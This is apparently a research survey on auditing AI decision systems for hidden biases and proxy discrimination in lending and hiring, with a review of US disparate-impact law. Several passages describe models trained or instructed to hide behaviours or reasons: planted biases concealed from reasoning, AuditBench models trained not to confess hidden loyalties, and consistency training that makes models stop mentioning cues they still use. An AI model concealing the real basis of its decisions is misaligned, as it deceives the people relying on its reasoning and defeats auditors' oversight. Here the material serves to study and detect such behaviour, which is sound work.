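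The total cost was $5,043, or about $97 per finding, and most of it paid for the tested models' answers to nearly 2.3 million rewritten files. For a new task with 1,000 files and 100 criteria, Arcuschin and colleagues estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model tested, which a bank could easily afford.

The bank can also make the correction less strict by splitting its files. It might explore all 50 criteria on 1,000 files, choose the five most promising, and test only those on another 1,500. The threshold is then 0.05/5 = 0.01. At the same rates as before, formal writing would be favoured by 90 to 45 in the second set, and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is about 0.0001. This works only if the bank chooses the five criteria before it looks at the second set.

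Strict thresholds make small effects hard to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that their usual samples could reliably detect effects of about four to five points if a fifth of the pairs disagreed. A criterion with a two-point effect would often go undetected.

In one of their own checks, they rewrote the résumés three times for nine criteria and tested Gemma 3 12B on every version. A stated willingness to relocate raised approvals by 2.2 to 3.1 points, although its effect had not been significant in the main search. The four criteria that had been significant in that search raised approvals by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. A criterion missing from the final list may therefore affect approvals as much as one on it.

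### Planted criteria and repeated searches

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the search could detect biases by planting some in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed the model to approve or refuse loans based on each of 20 criteria. In 40 of the 80 cases, the model had to hide the criterion from its reasoning, and in the other 40 it had to state it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), always in the right direction, and filtered out all 40 stated ones.

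The six misses came from the citation checker, which wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as citations of the factor. In a separate comparison on 100 answers, the checker agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and it erred more often by flagging citations the readers did not find than by missing ones they did. Such errors therefore make the search more likely to miss a real unstated factor than to report a false one.

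This is good evidence that the testing steps work, but weaker evidence that the search as a whole does. All 20 planted criteria came from the search's own earlier proposals, so the exercise could not test whether o3 would have thought of them. The biases were also blatant, because the instructions told the model to "always" approve one kind of applicant and "always" refuse the other. A planted preference of three points would have been closer to what the search found in ordinary use.

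Repeating the search gives some idea of its reliability. In five runs on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, Arcuschin and colleagues found a preference for women every time, preferences for good English and formal tone four times, and a preference for ethnic minorities twice. No run contradicted another. A bank that searched only once could easily miss a preference, so it should pool several runs and count all the criteria from every run when correcting the threshold.

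### Starting from the decisions

The o3 model used only the files to guess what might matter. A tester can instead look for patterns in decisions a system has already made.

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) describes an early tool for such searches. The developer supplies records of users and decisions and names the protected attributes, such as race or income. The program divides the users into smaller and smaller groups, choosing each split to make the link between a protected attribute and the decision as strong as possible. It looks for groups in one part of the data and tests them in another.

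The researchers simulated a shop that gave discounts to customers living near a competitor. Across the United States, 6% of poorer customers and 6% of richer ones paid the high price. Among white Californians, however, 8% of poorer customers paid it and only 4% of richer ones, a gap that a test of the whole population would have missed. FairTest can find affected groups that nobody listed, but it checks only for differences linked to listed attributes, so it would not discover a preference for formal prose unless the developer had recorded writing style and named it as protected.

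*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to name attributes. Its method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to describe each text with a few active features out of many. These features often match ideas that people recognise. A statistical model picks the features that best predict an outcome. A language model then compares texts in which a feature is strong with texts in which it is weak and describes the difference.

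The method produced 60 hypotheses about news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, of which 45 remained significant on new texts. The best of three alternative methods produced 24 that did. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock, for example, tended to get more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer. A run on the speeches cost $1.29, compared with about $70 for one of the alternatives.

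These were outcomes of human behaviour, not decisions by a language model. But *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied similar features to models' responses and found, for instance, that Grok-4 asked for more context far more often than GPT-5 did. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and they include fairness and auditing among the uses.

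The bank might find from such a search of its model's past decisions that applicants who mention a holiday are refused more often. That would only be a correlation, since people who borrow for holidays may also have higher debts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method so that a researcher can account for named factors, such as debts, when selecting features. The bank would still need a paired test to show that mentioning a holiday affected the decisions. It would also need many decisions to search, because Movva and colleagues trained on about 9,000 to 200,000 texts for these tasks.

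### Learning from a model's mistakes

Many developers use language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests these judges for 12 named biases, such as a preference for longer answers. In *BiasScope* (2026), Lai, Ou and colleagues started with seven known biases and tried to extend the list automatically.

Lai and colleagues had a "teacher" model rewrite the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to one of the known biases. When the judge chose the rewritten answer, they asked it to explain its choice and then to elaborate. The teacher identified any new biases in these explanations. The researchers then rewrote a separate set of wrong answers to appeal to each new bias, and kept the bias on the list if the judge made more errors than before. After up to four rounds, they had a list of between 14 and 48 biases, such as a preference for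 novel information, for each of seven small models.

The standard for keeping a bias was loose, since any rise in the error rate counted and there was no correction for the number of biases tested. A harmless rewrite would raise the error rate about half the time by chance, so some of the 48 biases are probably not real. Testing placebo rewrites that appealed to no bias would have shown how many false positives to expect.

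Answer length is another possible confound. On one benchmark, the rewritten answers raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points on average, but by only 2.2 points after the researchers cut them back to their original length. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that length does not explain the whole rise, but it may explain most of it. Cutting the answers may also have removed some of the biased wording.

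Each pair of answers that Lai and colleagues used had a correct choice, so anything that drew the judge to the wrong one was a fault. The bank can't identify faults this way because its loan files don't come with correct decisions.

### Audits by searchers who do not know the answer

A fairer test of the proposing step is to plant a behaviour and see whether a searcher who hasn't been told what it is can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret political loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

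The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for a text and returned the tested model's continuations all at once. With this tool, the investigator reached 87% on one set of models that researchers had taught the behaviour through documents describing it, but the tool helped much less on models they had taught through examples.

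The starting points of a search also affected what it found. One tool supplied conversations based on 106 ready-made scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage. With this tool, the investigator more often found a tendency to defer to users (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but less often found a concern for animal welfare (37, down from 60). Investigators also sometimes failed to guess correctly even when they had useful evidence.

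None of this work involved loans, and these behaviours may be easier or harder to spot than a three-point preference for formal prose. But the results suggest that a search can miss a large share of the behaviours present even when the searcher has ten guesses. The bank could run its own blind audit, in which one team plants a mild preference, perhaps for applicants who mention a dog, and another runs the whole search without knowing what to look for.

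| Method | What the tester must supply | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Files and a model to question | Criteria that the proposer overlooks or the model cites |
| FairTest | Decisions and named attributes | Attributes that nobody named |
| Movva and colleagues | Many texts with outcomes | Rare features, and whether a feature causes the outcome |
| Lai and colleagues | Known biases and correct answers | Faults unlike those in the judge's explanations |
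| AuditBench | A model to question | Behaviours that the investigator never triggers or recognises |

### What the proposer leaves out

An automated search tests only the criteria that a person or a program proposes. If 1% of loan files contain some feature, a random sample of 30 files has only a 26% chance of including it. Sorting the files into groups before sampling may improve the odds of including unusual files, but not of including a small detail in an otherwise ordinary file.

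The instructions to the proposer also narrow the search. Arcuschin and colleagues asked o3 to imagine what a "malicious or biased human" might pick up on, and to pay special attention to things that should not matter, such as protected attributes. This probably helps explain why so many findings concern sex and race. They also asked for general features with two opposite values. o3 would therefore be unlikely to propose a combination of car, postcode and birth year, as in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius's electricity company example, or a pattern that people have no word for.

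A bank could widen the search by pooling patterns from past decisions, suggestions from loan officers and complaints from refused applicants, then putting all these candidate criteria through the same paired tests. Arcuschin and colleagues' method accepts criteria proposed by people. The bank should also include a few placebo attributes, such as favourite colour, because a reported effect for one of them would probably indicate a fault in the search.

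Reading a model's stated reasoning is a poor substitute for these searches. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' side experiments, GPT-3.5 answered a political questionnaire in the role of a radical Republican. The role raised its agreement with the statements by 32 points, and the model mentioned the role 48% of the time. When it was told to hide the role, the effect was 39 points and the model never mentioned the role. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so stated reasoning has become a less complete record.

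### Who decides whether a criterion is permissible?

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and let whoever runs the search decide which effects are wrong. They had people check the citations and the quality of the rewritten files, but not judge whether each criterion was a fair reason for a decision. Researchers could collect those judgements with a survey like Heidary and colleagues', which asked Dutch consumers about pricing criteria.

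A lender's credit analysts can judge whether a criterion bears on repayment by checking it against past loans. They have no special authority on whether it demeans people or disadvantages one group too much, and their employer profits from a lenient answer. Applicants and members of the public could judge those questions, and a lawyer or regulator could compare the criterion with listed grounds and earlier rulings. A language model could sort a long list of candidate criteria, but a model that favours formal prose may also rate that preference as reasonable.

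The raters should first see the criterion without being told whom it favours, because someone who learns that a model prefers female applicants may answer differently from someone asked whether sex should count at all. The raters should then see the evidence, because it can change what the criterion appears to be.

Spanish ability in hiring is a good example. The job did not require Spanish, but many employers would consider a second language a modest merit. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test with other languages on four models, using 200 résumés for each. Spanish raised approval by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had almost no effect in most tests and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. None of these results remained significant after correction, but they hint that the models were responding to ethnicity rather than to language skills. A rater who would accept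 a preference for language skills might reject one based on ethnicity.

Testing criteria before judging them keeps the number of disputes manageable. The 52 findings reduce to six criteria. Most discrimination rules already cover sex, race and religion, which leaves a panel to debate English proficiency, formal tone and Spanish ability. Including the criteria that the models cite openly would add several dozen per model in hiring alone, although a panel could settle many of those, such as relevant work experience, in a few minutes.

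## Evidence that a permitted input stands in for a forbidden one

A panel might let a lending model use postcodes, since local jobs and house prices can affect whether people repay, but it would object if the model used them to infer whether applicants are Catholic or Protestant. To distinguish these uses, a tester has to learn what information the model gets from the postcode and whether its decision depends on that information.

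### Why deleting the attribute fails

Suppose half of the bank's applicants are Protestant and half are Catholic, and that 90% of the Protestants live in the north of the city and 90% of the Catholics in the south. If the bank deletes religion from its files, anyone who guesses an applicant's religion from their district will still be right nine times out of ten.

Deleting the postcode too may not help much. Suppose each file contains five other details, such as a first name or a school, and each points to the right religion 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the religion that most of them point to will be right 84% of the time, even though no single detail looks like a strong clue.

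Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, show how easily a permitted input can stand in for a forbidden one. They imagined a bank that makes loan decisions by predicting income, removed gender from a standard dataset, and trained a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions. The first question in the tree was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife".

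An input can also reveal religion without being a proxy for it. A subscription to a parish newsletter would identify most Catholics, but if the model doesn't use it, it has no effect on who gets a loan. Debts may have a large effect on decisions but no connection to religion, in which case they aren't a proxy either.

### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues look for proxies by treating a trained model as a program and examining the intermediate results it computes on the way to a decision. They say the program has *proxy use* of religion, for example, if one of those results is strongly associated with religion and also influences the decision.

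They measure association with *entropy*, *H*, which is the amount of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. For an intermediate result *X* and an attribute *Z*, the association is:

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

The bar means "given", so *H*(*Z* | *X*) is the uncertainty about religion that remains once the district is known. The association is 1 if district and religion each determine the other completely and 0 if they are unrelated. In the bank's city, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about religion remain once the district is known, and 0.47 bits about the district remain once religion is known. The total uncertainty about district and religion together is 1.47 bits, so the association is 1 − (0.47 + 0.47)/1.47, or 0.36.

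*Influence* is the probability that the decision changes when a tester replaces an applicant's intermediate result with that of another applicant chosen at random. Suppose the bank's model approves everyone with low debts, refuses everyone with high debts, and approves people with middling debts only if they live in the north. Debts are unrelated to religion or district, and 40% of applicants have low debts, 40% middling and 20% high. The district matters only for the middle group, and a random applicant comes from the other half of the city half the time, so the district's influence is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

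| Part of the model | Association with religion | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the applicant lives in the north | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Level of debt | 0 | 0.40 |
| The final decision | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The search for proxies then has four steps:

1. A program lists every part of the model that computes something, from single questions to whole branches.
2. It calculates the association and influence of each part, using records that include the protected attribute.
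3. It reports every part that exceeds a threshold on both measures. With thresholds of 0.10 for association and 0.05 for influence, it would report the bank's question about the north and neither of the other parts in the table.
4. A person decides whether each reported use is acceptable. If one is not, the program replaces something in or near that part with a constant, choosing the change that costs the least accuracy, and searches again.

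The bank's repair could treat everyone as a northerner, which would approve 80% of each religion, or as a southerner, which would approve 40%. Before the repair, the model approved 76% of Protestants and 44% of Catholics. This 32-percentage-point gap produces an association of only 0.04 between religion and the final decision, so small values on this scale can reflect large differences between groups.

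The measure works in both directions because a one-way measure would find proxy use in nearly every model. With enough inputs, someone can predict almost any attribute from the whole file. Suppose the bank prefers suburban postcodes, and the suburbs contain as many Catholics as Protestants. Someone could still predict religion from the full postcode, but not from whether the postcode is suburban, so the model does not use postcode as a proxy for religion.

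### Proxies that leave no gap in outcomes

A comparison of approval rates can miss a proxy. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that hides its preference by also offering loans to people who show little interest in borrowing and would probably turn them down. In the bank's city, the model might approve northerners who want a loan and southerners who don't. If half of each group wants one, the model approves 50% of Protestants and 50% of Catholics. Among people who want a loan, however, it approves 90% of Protestants and 10% of Catholics. The search would still find the proxy, because the question about the north still has an association of 0.36 with religion, and its influence on the decision is now 0.50.

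Detecting proxy use requires access to the program itself. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four natural requirements. Using the forbidden attribute directly must count as proxy use, replacing it with a perfect predictor must not change the verdict, adding an input that the model ignores must make no difference, and a model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute must pass. No such definition can meet all four because a proxy's effect can cancel out elsewhere in the program. As a result, two programs that make identical decisions about everyone can receive different verdicts, and an applicant might not see why the difference matters.

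*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by the same researchers, reports that the search found proxies they had planted in models trained on real data. The paper also acknowledges three weaknesses. The search considers one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that have a strong effect together, like the five details in the bank's files. Someone can evade it by rewriting the program. It also suits decision trees and simple scoring formulas much better than large neural networks, which would become impossibly long programs.

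### Capable predictors and missing attributes

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination more narrowly, as the use of a neutral input that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it correlates with membership of that group. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer that considers whether customers shop at a men's clothing store. This information helps predict claims because it reveals gender.

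The bank could apply this definition by comparing people within each religion. Suppose past Protestant borrowers repaid 80% of the time and Catholics 60%, wherever they lived, and that 78% of northerners and 62% of southerners repaid. The district then predicts repayment across all borrowers but not among Catholics alone or Protestants alone, so all of its usefulness comes from religion. If a factory closure in the south had instead made people of both religions there less likely to repay, the district would still predict repayment within each religion. Datta and colleagues' search would report the district in both cases and leave a person to judge the difference.

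Prince and Schwarcz argue that a capable system will find proxies without anyone intending it, whenever the forbidden attribute helps to predict the outcome and the system can't get the same information more directly. Training rewards a repayment model for accuracy, so if religion would improve its predictions and the bank withholds religion, the model gains accuracy by using the applicant's district instead. If the bank withholds the district too, the model can use surnames and schools, which are harder for a reviewer to recognise as proxies.

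The condition about more direct information matters. If Catholics in the city repay less often only because employers pay them less, adding religion or a proxy for it to a model that already includes everyone's income won't improve its predictions.

If a system is told only what to avoid, a longer list of forbidden inputs may therefore just move the problem to unlisted ones. The remedies Prince and Schwarcz suggest include allowing only approved criteria, which amounts to a permitted-reasons rule, and requiring statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the acceptable inputs. One way to isolate it is to include religion during training and then give every applicant the same average value for religion when making decisions. In the example above, the district would have no predictive power once religion was included, so the model would predict a 70% chance of repayment for everyone.

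Prince and Schwarcz's argument applies less directly to a language model that the bank only instructs, because nobody has trained that model to predict repayment at this bank. The model may still have learned associations between places, religions and reliability from its training text. If the bank later trains the model on its own loan records, the argument applies in full.

### Dialect as a signal of race

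Researchers have tested language models by changing signals in the text and observing the answers, because nobody can list a model's intermediate results as Datta and colleagues list the branches of a decision tree. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models passages in African American English and in standard American English without stating the speaker's race. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "A person who says [the passage] tends to be", and compared how likely they were to continue with various adjectives or occupations.

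The models, of which GPT-4 was the most advanced, associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict those speakers and sentence them to death. When the prompts named race, as in "The black person is", the associations were much more favourable. A developer who tested only prompts that named race could have concluded that the models had no such prejudice.

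These models are now old. Two studies of newer models, one by Arcuschin and colleagues and one by Priest, found that writing style changed decisions on loans and complaints by no more than about five percentage points. But neither isolated African American English, so they don't show whether the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured has disappeared.

Changing the dialect shows that wording affects the answer, but a model might mark down any non-standard English, whoever wrote it. To establish that the bank's model was responding to race, a tester would need to compare its responses to other dialects and ordinary spelling mistakes, or examine its internal workings.

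### Reading an inferred attribute inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to facts about a person described in the text. In *activation patching*, a researcher records the activations from one text, copies some of them into the model while it processes another text, and checks whether the output changes.

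Ahsan and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to study OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as it wrote descriptions of imaginary patients. They found that information about gender was concentrated in the middle layers, and that patching a single layer consistently changed the patient's gender in the text. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change. Patching gender during clinical prediction tasks could also alter the predictions, for example about a patient's risk of depression.

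This provides a rough equivalent of association and influence for language models. The bank could test its model in three steps:

1. Collect files from applicants who have volunteered their religion, and train a simple classifier to predict it from the model's activations when the file does not state it.
2. If the classifier succeeds on new files, replace the activations that indicate "Catholic" with those that indicate "Protestant", leaving the text of the file unchanged.
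3. Count how often the decision changes, and compare this with the effect of replacing a placebo attribute, such as whether the applicant plays chess.

The first step can succeed even if the model doesn't use religion, because a classifier may rely on the postcode the model has just read. Only the later steps test whether the decision depends on the inferred religion. They can also mislead, because the patch may change what the model represents about income or family size as well. A small change in decisions would be weak evidence unless it clearly exceeded the effect of the placebo.

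Ahsan and colleagues tested gender in medical text, so their results don't show that a model infers religion from a postcode and uses it to decide who gets a loan. To test for that, a bank would need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models generally don't provide. Researchers who have access can edit activations to reduce a bias as well as to detect it.

### The legal test of unequal outcomes

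Courts can challenge a proxy without access to the decider's mind or software, under a doctrine called *disparate impact* in the United States and indirect discrimination in many other countries. The US Supreme Court adopted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for certain jobs. The requirement excluded many Black workers and, as Datta and colleagues explain, had little to do with how well people did the work.

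*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes three stages in employment cases. The worker first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer may then reply that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

In a similar case against the bank, an applicant would start with the approval rates of 76% and 44% and show that the question about the north caused the gap. The bank would answer that northerners repay more often, 78% against 62%. The applicant could then propose a model that uses repayment history instead, predicts repayment equally well and approves the two groups at closer rates. The applicant could also point out that district does not predict repayment among people of the same religion, which would weaken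 the bank's defence considerably.

Comparing outcomes and searching for proxies can give different results. The bank that approves keen northerners and unenthusiastic southerners has equal approval rates for both regions, so it would pass a simple comparison of outcomes. An input can also produce unequal outcomes without standing in for a forbidden one. A debt limit may exclude more Catholics because they have more debt, and a court may accept the limit as a fair measure of ability to repay.

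### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Federal agencies then began to withdraw their rules:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.
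- In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its own regulations and leave the standard to the courts, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains.
- In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims.
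- In June the Transportation Department rescinded part of its rules, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

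The Justice Department's main objection to disparate-impact law is that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will start basing decisions on race. Knappenberger reports a June 2026 opinion in which the department's lawyers argued that the law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. They also said that an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Under that standard, a lender could probably keep its preference for northern postcodes.

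The objection has some force, because a bank that chooses between two models by comparing approval rates for Catholics and Protestants is taking religion into account. But it need not consider any applicant's religion when it decides on their loan, and removing the question about the north would put every applicant under the same rule. People who think equality forbids only different rules for different people will see little wrong with this remedy, but those who object to any choice made with group outcomes in mind will reject it.

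The legal dispute over lending is about how to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Act's text contains none of the language about effects that courts have relied on in other laws, but acknowledges that House and Senate reports from the 1970s supported an effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from a group that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

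The agencies have changed their regulations and enforcement, not the statutes. People can still bring disparate-impact claims under the main employment and housing laws, because the Supreme Court has accepted such claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in areas that housing law does not cover, such as personal loans, credit cards and car finance. Most of the imaginary bank's loans would be in these areas. Choosing postcodes to exclude Catholics would still be intentional discrimination, but an applicant would have to prove the intent, which is difficult when a model found the pattern by itself.

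State laws also remain in force. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Lenders are contesting at least one state's approach. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

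### The Illinois ban on postcodes as proxies

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination on protected grounds, and from using zip codes (US postcodes) as a proxy for those grounds. According to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2025), the law covers decisions from recruitment and promotion to discipline and dismissal, and employers must tell employees when they use AI.

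People can disagree about what the words "as a proxy" cover. An employer might use postcodes to estimate applicants' commuting times. If the model ranks nearby applicants higher and most of them are white, a court would have to decide whether the employer was using postcodes as a proxy for race or as a measure of distance. Comparing applicants of different races who live equally far away would help, since an employer selecting for short commutes should treat them alike.

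Naming a proxy makes the most familiar case easier to recognise, much as California's list of suspect reasons does for jury selection. But if Prince and Schwarcz are right, a capable model without postcodes may use schools, telephone area codes or previous employers instead. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects could cover those, so the two bans work better together than the postcode ban would alone.

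### Tests that need a named attribute

All of these methods require someone to choose the forbidden attribute first. The bank also needs to know which applicants are Catholic before it can calculate an association, compare repayment within each religion, train a classifier on activations or measure a gap in approvals. Lenders often lack such records, and Datta and colleagues accept that an auditor may have to infer the attribute to check that the model doesn't infer it. Some existing data may also disappear. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the EEOC wants to drop a 60-year-old requirement for many private employers to report the make-up of their workforces.

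The problem is worse for an open list. Suppose the model marks down loan applications written in informal prose because such prose indicates that the applicant grew up in foster care. A panel might well decide that this is an impermissible reason to refuse a loan. But unless someone thinks of it, nobody will collect the records needed to test for it, and searches for proxies for race, sex and religion may find nothing. A paired test could still show that informal prose lowers the chance of approval, but not that the prose stands in for a childhood in care, so the panel might accept the result as a harmless preference for clear writing.

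Many legitimate inputs are also partly proxies. When Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on Japanese credit records without gender, the tree split first on whether the applicant was jobless. This split had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the whole model. Datta and colleagues suggest that a lender could still justify using it because unemployment affects people's ability to repay. The article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers gradually develop caps on how much "proxy power" a variable may have.

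A cap on association would settle some cases, but it would have to apply to combinations of inputs as well as single ones. In the bank's files, each of the five details that reveal religion 70% of the time has an association of about 0.06 with it, so all five would pass a cap of 0.10. Their majority verdict has an association of about 0.22 and would fail. A tester could find that combination in a short program, but a language model can combine details in far more ways than anyone could list.

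## Training experiments and whether they carry over to unlisted criteria

Nobody can list every combination of details that a language model might use, so a developer may hope that training it against a few bad criteria will make it drop others too. The developer can check by leaving some criteria out of the training and measuring the effects of these *held-out criteria* before and after training.

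Suppose formal writing raises approvals by eight percentage points in the bank's model, and mentioning a holiday lowers them by five. The bank trains the model to ignore writing style and leaves holidays out of the training files. Afterwards, formal writing raises approvals by two points and mentioning a holiday lowers them by four. The training has removed 75% of the effect of formal writing but only 20% of the held-out holiday effect.

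The bank also needs a control, such as a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on ordinary files, because any extra training may shift a model's decisions. If 9% of pairs get different decisions, as in the earlier example, the bank would need about 14,000 pairs in each measurement to reliably detect a one-point change between the results before and after training. That is twice as many as it needs to detect a one-point effect in a single measurement, because chance affects both sets of results.

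The closest experiments mostly use multiple-choice questions instead of decisions about people. Their criterion is a *cue*, a piece of text that points to one answer without giving evidence for it.

### One trained cue and eight held-out ones

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without a cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo in three steps:

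1. They asked the model a question without a cue and saved its reasoning and answer.
2. They added a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, and chose the suggested option at random.
3. They trained the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

This training method works without anyone knowing the right answers. The training data contained one type of cue, a user's suggestion, in about 64 wordings. Chua and colleagues tested nine types of cue on question sets they had not used in training. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two options, they measured how often the model changed its answer.

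| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black square beside an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Misleading outcomes of past bets | 34% | 33% | 25% |
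| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the effect of the held-out cues fell by an average of 37%. The control accounts for about a third of the held-out reduction, so most of it came from training on the cue. This is good evidence that training against one criterion can reduce the effect of others. But the reductions for held-out cues ranged from 71% to about 5%, and the researchers found no obvious pattern that a developer could use to predict which criteria will improve.

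Variety in the training data helped. With only one wording of the suggestion, the average held-out reduction was 20%. But the training did not make the model more consistent when GPT-4 reworded the questions. This is a bad sign for the imaginary bank, because writing style is present throughout an applicant's paragraph, whereas a suggested answer is a separate remark that a model can learn to ignore.

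### Weaker transfer in later experiments

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method on Google's models and added a version that matches the model's activations instead of its written response. Gemma 3 4B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 62% of the time before training, 74% after output training and 73% after activation training. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 86%, 89% and 87%. These tests used new questions but the same type of cue as the training, so they don't show whether the resistance carries over to other types of cue.

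In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods on the same data. One method matches the model's output, one its activations, one its attention patterns (which govern how much each piece of text draws on the others), and one how often it gives the suggested answer. They trained two small models on user suggestions and tested them on five other types of cue. The table shows how often a cue made a model switch from a correct answer to the wrong one the cue named.

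| Model and cue | Before | Output | Activations | Attention | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, trained cue | 49.0% | 11.6% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, held-out cues | 54.6% | 42.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained cue | 55.5% | 35.0% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, held-out cues | 42.1% | 42.1% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |

Every method worked better on the trained cue than on the others. Matching outputs gave Llama no average improvement on held-out cues, but its results on two of them changed a lot in opposite directions. It became less likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in its earlier reply (from 75% to 58%), but much more likely to accept an argument for a wrong answer (from 51% to 74%). Gemma's result for rate matching overstates its resistance to cues, because after training it answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and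 a model that usually answers D will seem to resist cues for other letters.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models on a different cue, an argument for a wrong answer. Output matching reduced the average effect of five held-out cues on Llama 3.1 8B but not on GPT-OSS-20B, which became more likely to defend a planted answer. Reporting only the average over a bank's held-out criteria could therefore hide a criterion on which training had made the model's behaviour worse.

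### Models that stop mentioning a cue

Output training teaches a model to reproduce a response that was written without the cue and so never mentions it. Imran and colleagues counted how often models acknowledged a cue when it had changed their answer. After output training, both models acknowledged the cue much less often, for the held-out cues as well as the trained one. The control had no such effect. Penalising a model directly for citing a bad reason can likewise teach it to stop citing the reason while still using it.

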